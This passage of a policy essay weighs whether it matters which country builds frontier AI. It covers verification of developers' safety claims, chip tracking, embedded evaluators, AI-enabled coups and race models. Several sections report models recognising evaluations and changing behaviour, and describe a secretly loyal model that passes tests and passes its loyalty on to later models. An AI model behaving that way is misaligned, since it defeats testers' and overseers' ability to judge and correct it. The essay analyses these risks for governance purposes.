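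The Chinese government's demands probably matter more. Companies have worked hard to control what their chatbots will discuss, because they can't offer them to the public otherwise. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that the leading models avoided giving forbidden answers but could still handle open-ended questions. So Chinese developers can control their models' behaviour when the state insists on it. They have had no equally strong reason to test for risks from biological weapons or loss of control, which is consistent with their poor grades for risk assessment and better grades for handling current harms.

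This may change. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes a call for laws, technical monitoring and emergency plans to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also considers what might happen if a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. The government might let the company release it with little interference, limit access at first to ministries and trusted companies, or keep the model secret. If the government let the company decide, the company's own safety effort would matter a great deal. If the government stepped in, it could require much more testing than it does now, as it already has for political content, but foreigners might never see the results.

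## Can anyone check what a rival state's developer says about safety?

An American official can't inspect DeepSeek's offices to check whether the company follows the risk policy it published in December 2026. This is the basis of an argument that a developer's identity matters even if Chinese companies are just as careful as American ones. A government has to act on what it knows, and it knows much less about a rival's developers than about its own. If it can't tell a careful foreign developer from a careless one, it has to plan for either.

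A state may also refuse to slow down its own companies, because a rival could promise to do the same and secretly carry on. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state that took precautions alone could weaken its own AI industry and still face the same hazards from other countries' systems.

Verification means checking such promises without relying on the word of whoever made them. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board covers checks on how developers train their systems, what the systems can do, and whether anyone has tested their safety properly.

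### What a claim is worth

A developer's own claim about safety can be weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer tests its models properly, and the developer then announces that it does. Suppose also that 95 per cent of careful developers would announce this, as would 70 per cent of careless ones, because the claim is easy to make and hard for outsiders to disprove. Out of 100 careful and 100 careless developers, 165 would make the claim, and 95 of those would be careful. The official's estimate should therefore rise to 95 ÷ 165, or only about 58 per cent.

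Now suppose instead that inspectors visit, and that careful developers pass 95 per cent of the time and careless ones 10 per cent. If the developer passes, the official's belief that it is careful should rise from 50 per cent to 95 ÷ 105, or about 90 per cent.

This also affects how much risk the official has to plan for. If a careful developer had a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careless one 20 per cent, the official would start with an estimate of 11 per cent. The announcement would lower that to just under 10 per cent, and a successful inspection would lower it to about 4 per cent. Even if the developer had been careful all along, the official would have had no good reason to treat it as careful without the inspection.

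If the official can't check the claim at all, the estimate stays where it was, because being unable to verify a claim is not evidence that it is false. A developer's silence could be evidence of carelessness, since on these figures only 5 careful developers would say nothing, compared with 30 careless ones. But this assumes that careful developers usually make safety claims, and a careful Chinese company that already reports to its regulator might not.

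A refusal to allow inspections is similarly ambiguous. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. That inference makes sense once a state has agreed to inspections, but a company that has made no such agreement may refuse in order to protect its trade secrets from a rival's inspectors.

### Testing the finished model

The easiest way to check many Chinese developers' safety claims is to download their models and test them. This requires skilled testers and enough chips to run the models, but no permission from the company or Beijing. The US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek showed that outsiders can learn a lot this way about jailbreaks and other weaknesses.

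Baker and colleagues give several reasons why testing public products isn't enough. A developer may keep a more dangerous model for internal use, such as cyberattacks or unsafe research. A dishonest developer might also recognise testers on its online service by their questions or internet addresses and give them specially prepared answers. Testing also shows little about how the developer trained the model. If a model helps with a dangerous request, testers may not be able to tell whether its safeguards never worked or someone removed them later.

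Downloading the weights prevents the company from tampering with the answers, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this ability, known as evaluation awareness, from a change in behaviour. A model could notice a test and still act as it would anywhere else.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. So even an expert government institute with access to an unreleased model couldn't be sure that it was seeing the model's ordinary behaviour. This is a problem for testing any capable model, whichever country its developer is in.

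The 96 per cent figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring that. cheema reports that in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings from inside the model linked a real choice it made to its treating the situation as a test, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

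In the invented example, suppose a careless developer's model could often detect the inspection and behave well until it ended. If this raised the careless developers' pass rate from 10 to 40 per cent, a pass would lift the official's belief to only about 70 per cent.

Testers can also watch what a model does and read its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

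### Checking the training run

Arms inspectors have often been able to rely on physical measurements. For a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, for example, experts developed equipment that distinguished between types of missile by measuring neutrons (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). Nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting in advance that an AI system will do harm. Inspectors can measure what chips do, however, and most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with those measurements.

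A developer could keep its code, its data and copies of the weights from different stages of training to show that it trained a model as described. Inspectors could rerun a few stretches of the training on computers they trust and check whether the resulting weights match the saved copies. They could also look for undeclared work by using power meters to estimate how much computing the developer's chips did in total. If a data centre ran at full power for 90 days and the declared work accounts for only 60, the developer has to explain the remaining 30 days.

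Developers won't want a rival's inspectors reading their code. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way around this:

1. Equipment in the developer's data centre produces a short string of characters from the code, data and weights. The string, called a cryptographic commitment, doesn't reveal the material but will no longer match if anyone changes it.
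2. The developer later sends the material to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and secured together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the string, run the other country's secret tests on it, and release only the results.

In principle, a Chinese developer could use this system to prove that its model had passed an American test without showing anyone the model, and an American developer could do the same with a Chinese test.

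The main methods have different weaknesses, and Baker and colleagues recommend combining several of them.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a downloadable model | How that model behaves | Weights, chips and skilled testers | Secret models, and models that recognise tests |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer's records are genuine | Code, data, saved weights and trusted computers | Records designed to fool the check |
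| Security features in chips | Which code and data the chips used | Chips that both countries trust | Hidden flaws, and older chips without the features |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Equipment that both countries have inspected | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Sensors and secure enclosures in data centres | Small violations within the margin of error |
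| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know about violations | Safe ways to report, and access to staff | A small, loyal team, or people who lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Secret sites and false declarations | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking | Evidence that other countries can't easily check |

Only the verification methods that rely on people, and some tests of public models, are close to ready. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on the computing inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take years, partly because nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. An agreement relying on such features would require China to trust Nvidia's chips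 and the United States to trust Huawei's.

Better equipment also can't make a poor test informative. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors might prove that a model scored below some limit without knowing whether staying below it prevents the danger. If the model detected the test and changed its behaviour, inspectors using the neutral data centre would accurately record a misleading result.

### Finding the chips

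Inspectors can attach monitoring devices only to chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as dangerous systems came to need less computing.

The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming companies. Most of the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI had located far fewer chips than it had traced to owners, identifying the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total. Governments could do better, since Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites.

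Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a site just below that size would need nearly ten months to complete 10²⁶ operations, roughly the threshold in several national rules and proposals. A government could therefore hide a training run of this size, but it would have to spend many months on it or use several sites together.

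New chips are easier to follow because only a few companies make the most important parts and machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. Inspectors would need access to China's chip factories as well as those that supply Nvidia.

Signals can also help to prove where a chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check in which trusted computers in known places send a signal to the chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a four-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia was still in the region, but not what the company was using it for.

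### Outsiders inside the companies

Placing outsiders inside a company is one of the few serious checks that can start immediately. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, access similar to its employees'.

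Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The evaluators can examine this information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions.

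Two reports from November show what such access can achieve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outsider with only Anthropic's report would have had trouble reaching that conclusion.

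METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the limits more clearly. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

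Redactions don't always matter this much. METR ran an earlier pilot inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In early December Reuters reported a White House announcement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The value of those audits will depend on what the auditors can see, what they can publish and whether they can criticise the companies that hired them.

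Outside evaluators' access to Chinese developers is less clear. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in its risk assessments. All five are American, though Chinese developers may have admitted other evaluators. Fangcun AI's tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are a weaker check because Fangcun had no special access. Chinese regulators can demand more from companies than Fangcun can, but an American official relying on their findings would have to trust them.

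### How it looks from Beijing

A Chinese official has much the same trouble checking American developers' safety claims. METR can tell the public that Anthropic's models pose a low risk, but the official can't see the redacted evidence. METR also works with American, British and European government bodies, so Beijing has little reason to regard it as neutral, even if it is independent of Anthropic.

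American developers are harder to check in one respect. American researchers can download DeepSeek's models, but Chinese researchers can't download Claude and may not even be able to use it as ordinary customers. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that Anthropic bars access from China and by companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The same article mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, work that Beijing could not learn about by testing the public version of Claude.

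Anyone, even an official in Beijing, has reason to give an American company's public claims somewhat more weight than a Chinese company's. American developers face California's disclosure rules, and journalists, courts and former employees sometimes expose false claims. In the invented example, if fear of exposure meant that only 40 per cent of careless developers claimed to have tested properly, the claim would raise an official's belief to 70 per cent instead of 58. But the risk of exposure adds little credibility to claims about secret government projects, which journalists and courts rarely get to examine.

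The argument from verification therefore depends on the relationship between the developer and whoever is judging it. It gives the US government a reason to worry about Chinese developers and the Chinese government a reason to worry about American ones, but it can't show which country's developers are more dangerous.

### When to deny chips and when to build checks

Suppose the 200 invented developers are all Chinese and all want American chips. A ban based on nationality would deny chips to all of them, including the 100 careful ones. If chips were instead sold to any developer that passed the inspection, 95 of the careful developers and 10 of the careless ones would get them. If any one of those 10 could cause a global catastrophe, an official might reasonably prefer the ban, provided it worked.

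The case for denying rivals chips and model weights, instead of checking what they do, is strongest while good inspections don't exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international cooperation may not be necessary if strong chip controls and very strong security for model weights preserve the American lead. But officials would still need tools to find smuggled chips, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that those tools could later help monitor an international agreement.

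Verification becomes more attractive if an export ban is failing, or if each country would slow down but fears that the other would cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some bans on sales to whole countries. American companies could then sell more chips while the checks served the bans' security aims. The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its existing talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The two countries could start before agreeing on any limits, which matters because the equipment may take years to develop.

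Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries and finds that it can hold when enough monitoring to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But if the countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier more quickly, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, the pause can hold for just under 19 months. Limiting new chips or catching cheating earlier could slow this loss of response time.

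If the only objection to a Chinese developer is that nobody can check its safety claims, the developer could answer by accepting inspectors and monitoring devices. An official who would still refuse to sell it chips needs another reason, such as fear of what the Chinese government would do with a powerful system that worked as intended.

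## If the system stays under control, does it matter who controls it?

An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can still cause a catastrophe if the owner wants to conquer another country or crush dissent at home. Better alignment would not protect the victims, so people who expect alignment to succeed have good reason to worry about who the owner will be. In the United States, people with this worry often conclude that democracies must stay ahead of China's government in AI.

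### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two ways the competition could stand in 2028, when the company expects AI to be transforming economies and societies.

In the first scenario, a few American companies make the best models in 2028. Chinese models are 12 to 24 months behind, and the gap is growing. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, while Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The advantage deters attacks on the United States and gives Washington leverage over Beijing, including on AI safety.

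In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing gets companies and government departments to adopt them quickly, so China benefits more from slightly weaker models. Its military hackers gain access to important infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and the cheap AI they offer gives Beijing influence there. Anthropic thinks the outcome depends largely on whether Washington restricts China's access to American chips and models.

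Anthropic warns in its introduction that China might overtake the United States, but in its detailed version of the bad scenario, China is still slightly behind and is dangerous because it uses good models widely. Anthropic gives three main reasons to fear such a rival: AI could shift the military balance, let the Communist Party repress people without human enforcers, and let authoritarian governments shape the rules for the technology.

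### Turning a better model into military power

In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential version of the military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could produce a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade.

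Aschenbrenner's main example was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He didn't expect nuclear weapons to save the weaker side, because better sensors might find its submarines and tiny drones might sabotage its missiles.

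The Gulf War shows what an army can do with better weapons, but not that a country with better AI would get such weapons in time. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. His success in forecasting computing trends is little evidence that a lead in AI would bring military dominance.

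Bauschard makes this objection to Amodei, who has said that Chinese projects that lead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's argument "more asserted than demonstrated". A country could have the best model and still be behind in robotics, cyber defence or manufacturing. A drone force also needs minerals, factories, supply lines and trained units, which a higher benchmark score doesn't provide. Bauschard asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will outlast the next model release.

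Anthropic's best argument that it does matter concerns hacking. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Hacking requires little manufacturing, so a lead in AI could quickly become a real advantage. But defenders can use the same kind of model to fix flaws, as Firefox's makers did, so the advantage might not last.

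The evidence on drones is weaker. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It claims that new capabilities could reach the battlefield within weeks, but gives no example of this happening so quickly. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, says that the companies building China's most advanced models have little or no connection to its military. Both accounts could be broadly right about DeepSeek, because an army can use an open-weight model without its developer's help. If so, the developer's intentions are little reassurance.

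A large lead could also cause the war that its supporters hope to prevent. The Cairo Review warns that neither the United States nor China will know exactly how close the other is to a decisive system. China might attack American data centres, or act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States get so far ahead that China agrees to safety rules in return for non-interference and a share of the benefits. But he also expects strong incentives to strike first, so China might attack before the United States offers this deal.

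### Repression and rules

A dictator with robotic police and soldiers would no longer depend on human guards who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner thinks this could make a dictatorship permanent, because nobody would be left to stage a coup or join a rebellion. He says he supports democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and wants societies to remain able to correct their mistakes.

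The evidence for automated repression is stronger than the evidence for military domination, because China already uses AI this way. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. More recently, China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026, made Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbade parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. It also claims to apply to foreigners abroad. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could realistically supply enough labour to enforce such a broad law. This shows why the government would want automated enforcement, but not how well it would work.

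State control of information still has gaps today. The Carnegie Endowment describes how a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality. The video spread quickly online before Chinese authorities asked media platforms to retract it.

But a government can spy on its own citizens with any model that is good enough, even if other countries have better ones. In Anthropic's better scenario, China still gets 2028-level AI a year or two later. An American lead would therefore delay this kind of repression, and would prevent it only if the United States used the extra time to change what Beijing does. The military argument depends much more directly on who is ahead.

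The claim about rules has the least evidence. Anthropic argues that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape how everyone develops and uses it. Its most concrete example is China's export of surveillance technology, which has helped autocrats in other countries suppress dissent. This shows that exporting tools can spread a way of governing, but those autocrats presumably already wanted to suppress dissent. A democracy that rented a cheap Chinese data centre wouldn't have to adopt Chinese laws on AI.

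In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter ChinAI, compares Anthropic's beliefs to religious dogma and accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contradictory evidence. One passage in *2028* partly supports this complaint. Anthropic treats Chinese executives' statements that chip controls hurt them as confirmation that the controls work, but when Chinese officials say the controls are futile, it suggests they are trying to influence American policy. Both readings may be correct, but together they leave little that anyone in China could say to change Anthropic's mind.

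### A coup in any country

A democracy that builds the system first might not remain a democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in any country, including an established democracy. Anyone planning a coup now needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the paper describes three ways AI could remove that need.

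- A head of state or military leader could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to that leader and not to the law. If enough of the army consisted of such systems, the leader could order them to seize power without having to persuade any soldiers.
- The head of an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him. The model would behave normally in tests, and the army or government might put it to work without knowing about its hidden loyalty. If the model also helped to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on.
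- A few people inside a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They could use them for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design, and become steadily more powerful until nobody could stop them.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend checking models for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the best systems, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier. These measures would limit a president, a chief executive, or a general.

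A bigger American lead could make the third route easier. In Anthropic's better scenario, a few American companies have models that nobody else can match for a year or more. This would help the United States resist a foreign dictator, but it would also give a few Americans the exclusive access that the coup paper warns about. Barak says that a future under a small group of unelected people would be bad even if everyone were well off.

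Amodei recognises part of this danger. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 essay in which he compares a country with AI fighting one without it to Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. In the essay, he also calls for a ban on the domestic use of autonomous weapons and tighter limits on mass surveillance.

Democracies still start with an advantage, since a would-be dictator must overcome elections, courts and a free press. In China, power is already concentrated, so its leaders wouldn't need a coup to misuse AI. The coup argument means that a system in American hands could still cause harm, depending on who inside the country can give it orders, but it doesn't make the United States as dangerous as China.

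### Chinese fears of an American monopoly

Some Chinese researchers fear American companies for similar reasons. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post that DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote in September. Liu thinks AI could lead to a society where everyone lives much better, which he calls communism, or to one like the video game Cyberpunk 2077, where a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He particularly fears Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI, which he compares to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

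Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but found that commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported the post. Several prominent media outlets, including state-owned Yicai, also covered it sympathetically. Forum comments are a poor substitute for a survey, and DeepSeek hasn't endorsed Liu's views. Still, the reaction suggests that part of the Chinese AI community sees Anthropic much as Anthropic sees the Communist Party, as a group that outsiders couldn't hold to account if it controlled the best AI.

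Courts and voters constrain Anthropic far more than anyone constrains the Party, but that gives less comfort to people in China, who can't vote in American elections. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticizes *2028* for promoting tougher measures against China instead of dialogue. Anthropic does support talks on AI safety, but it thinks they will go best when the United States has a large lead, which is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

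### How the difficulty of alignment changes the answer

Fear of how a rival would use AI and fear of misalignment can lead to opposite policies. A builder's good intentions can help less if alignment is harder.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much it matters who controls the system. Suppose losing control of it would do 100 units of harm. If it stayed under control, it would do 40 units of harm under a rival state and 10 under a friendly one, where a coup is still possible. Suppose also that the friendly state's developer is more careful than the rival's.

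| Difficulty of alignment | Chance of keeping control (friendly / rival) | Expected harm (friendly / rival) | Part of the gap due to care | Part of the gap due to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% / 97% | 10.9 / 41.8 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Difficult | 70% / 40% | 37 / 76 | 27 | 12 |
| Nearly impossible | 3% / 1% | 97.3 / 99.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

In the middle row, the friendly developer has a 30 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm and a 70 per cent chance of causing 10, so its expected harm is 37 units. The part due to use is the gap that would remain if the friendly developer were as careless as the rival.

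On these figures, who builds the system matters most when alignment is difficult but possible, mainly because developers differ in how careful they are. When alignment is easy, it matters almost entirely because they differ in how they would use the system. When alignment is nearly impossible, it hardly matters who builds it. If two developers are equally careful, only the difference in use remains, and its effect on risk is proportional to the chance of keeping control, so halving that chance also halves the weight a rival's intentions should get.

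If a permanent dictatorship were almost as bad as extinction, the rival's harm might be 90 units instead of 40. The gap due to use would then increase to about 78 in the easy case but would still be less than 1 in the hardest case.

Racing to build first can also make it more likely that people lose control of the system. Suppose the developers are equally careful, and racing raises the friendly developer's chance of finishing first from 50 to 80 per cent. With the original harms, racing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of keeping control by less than about 11 per cent of its starting value. This limit is about 10 percentage points if the chance starts at 95 per cent, and about 1 point if it starts at 10 per cent.

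Anthropic and Aschenbrenner reply that a large lead also gives the leader time for safety work. That supports racing only if the leader would use the time that way and didn't take dangerous risks to get it.

The two dangers can also make each other worse. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people attempting a coup would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. That could make it easier for a misaligned system to take over. A government that replaced its soldiers with AI would run a similar risk.

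Greenblatt's estimates of the chance of an AI takeover range from 7 to 45 per cent, which leaves at least a 55 per cent chance of avoiding one. On those estimates, it matters a great deal who would control the system. If failure is almost certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it matters very little who builds a superintelligence. Someone who shares their view may still expect people to keep control of weaker systems, such as models that find flaws in software, and it already matters which government gets those first. Most of Anthropic's evidence concerns these weaker systems.

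## Is the world safer with fewer frontier developers?

Keeping Chinese companies away from the frontier would mean fewer frontier developers, and some people think this alone would make the world safer, even if Chinese and American companies were equally careful. There would be fewer chances for one developer to do something reckless. The remaining developers might also feel less pressure to hurry and find it easier to agree on limits. These arguments can conflict, because a few developers who hate each other may race harder than a larger group who get along.

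### One reckless developer is enough

Suppose six well-meaning developers could each release a system that would do more harm than good, and each judges the danger separately. If five hold back but one underestimates the danger, the system still comes out. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. It shows that when well-meaning people each act on their own judgement, somebody will take such a step more often than is best for everyone.

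If each of n developers has the same chance p of acting recklessly, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer has a probability p of not holding back, the chance that all n developers hold back is (1 − p)^n, and the risk that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5 per cent, the risk is about 14 per cent for three developers, 26 per cent for six and 46 per cent for twelve. The risk more than triples between three developers and twelve, even though each developer is as careful as before.

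These figures depend heavily on the assumption that developers' mistakes are independent. Developers in different countries use similar methods and read the same papers, so they may make the same mistakes at the same time. For example, there might be a 4 per cent chance that a flaw in their common methods misleads all of them, with separate mistakes bringing each developer's total risk to 5 per cent. Each additional developer would then add much less to the overall risk.

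| Developers | All mistakes independent | Most mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| 12 | 46.0% | 15.3% | 5.0% |

If six developers share most of their mistakes, finding and fixing the common flaw would lower the risk from 9.8 to about 6 per cent, while closing half the companies would lower it only to 7 per cent. With twelve developers, closing half would lower the risk more than fixing the flaw would.

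The formula also uses the same p for every developer, although one careless developer can account for most of the total risk. It assumes that p stays the same as developers join or leave, which is doubtful if they are racing. Finally, it counts the risk from every developer, but if the first superintelligence either killed everyone or stopped anyone else from building another, only the first builder's mistakes would matter.

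Developers could reduce the curse without anyone leaving the field. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may have overpaid. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding lower. Similarly, a developer that is alone in wanting to release a system could treat the others' restraint as evidence that it is mistaken. But it has to know that the others could have released something similar and chose not to, and competing companies often keep that secret.

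Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which people defer more readily to the rest of the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, points out that they concede history doesn't clearly support the principle. Dissidents and inventors have often been right to ignore everyone else. That record is less reassuring about superintelligence, since humanity survived earlier dissidents' mistakes but might not survive a mistake with superintelligence. Still, a larger group is also more likely to have a member who does something useful alone, such as publishing a flaw the others would have kept quiet.

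### How competition changes the amount of care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might change the care developers take. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, while the losers' systems do no harm.

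A team's payoff depends on what happens:

- If it builds a working system first, it gets 1.
- If a rival builds a working system first, it gets 1 − e.
- If anyone causes a disaster, it gets 0.

Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, even a weak team can overtake most of the others by dropping its precautions.

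Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and if it does win, its system is now more dangerous by ε, so it loses ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

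s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n

Each team therefore chooses a safety level of μ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. Otherwise, adding teams increases the risk. Each team becomes less likely to win, so its own carelessness does it less harm on average, while the benefit of reducing safety stays the same.

In the model, enmity (e) and the number of teams affect risk only through their product. With μ at 1, two bitter enemies with e at 1 face a 50 per cent risk of disaster, while six friendlier teams with e at 0.25 face a 33 per cent risk. The model therefore gives no general reason to prefer two developers to six without knowing how hostile they are to each other.

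The results change when teams know more. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following risks when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. The second team is usually closer behind in a larger field, so adding teams always raises the risk.

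When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks. Adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win, and if skill matters enough, this can outweigh the danger from extra competition. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two once μ, which measures how much skill matters, exceeds about 3.8.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, while splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. They also find that teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. Nobody has measured enmity or μ for real AI companies, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that all teams dislike each other equally, which is plainly untrue of a race involving both allied and rival states.

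### When better information helps

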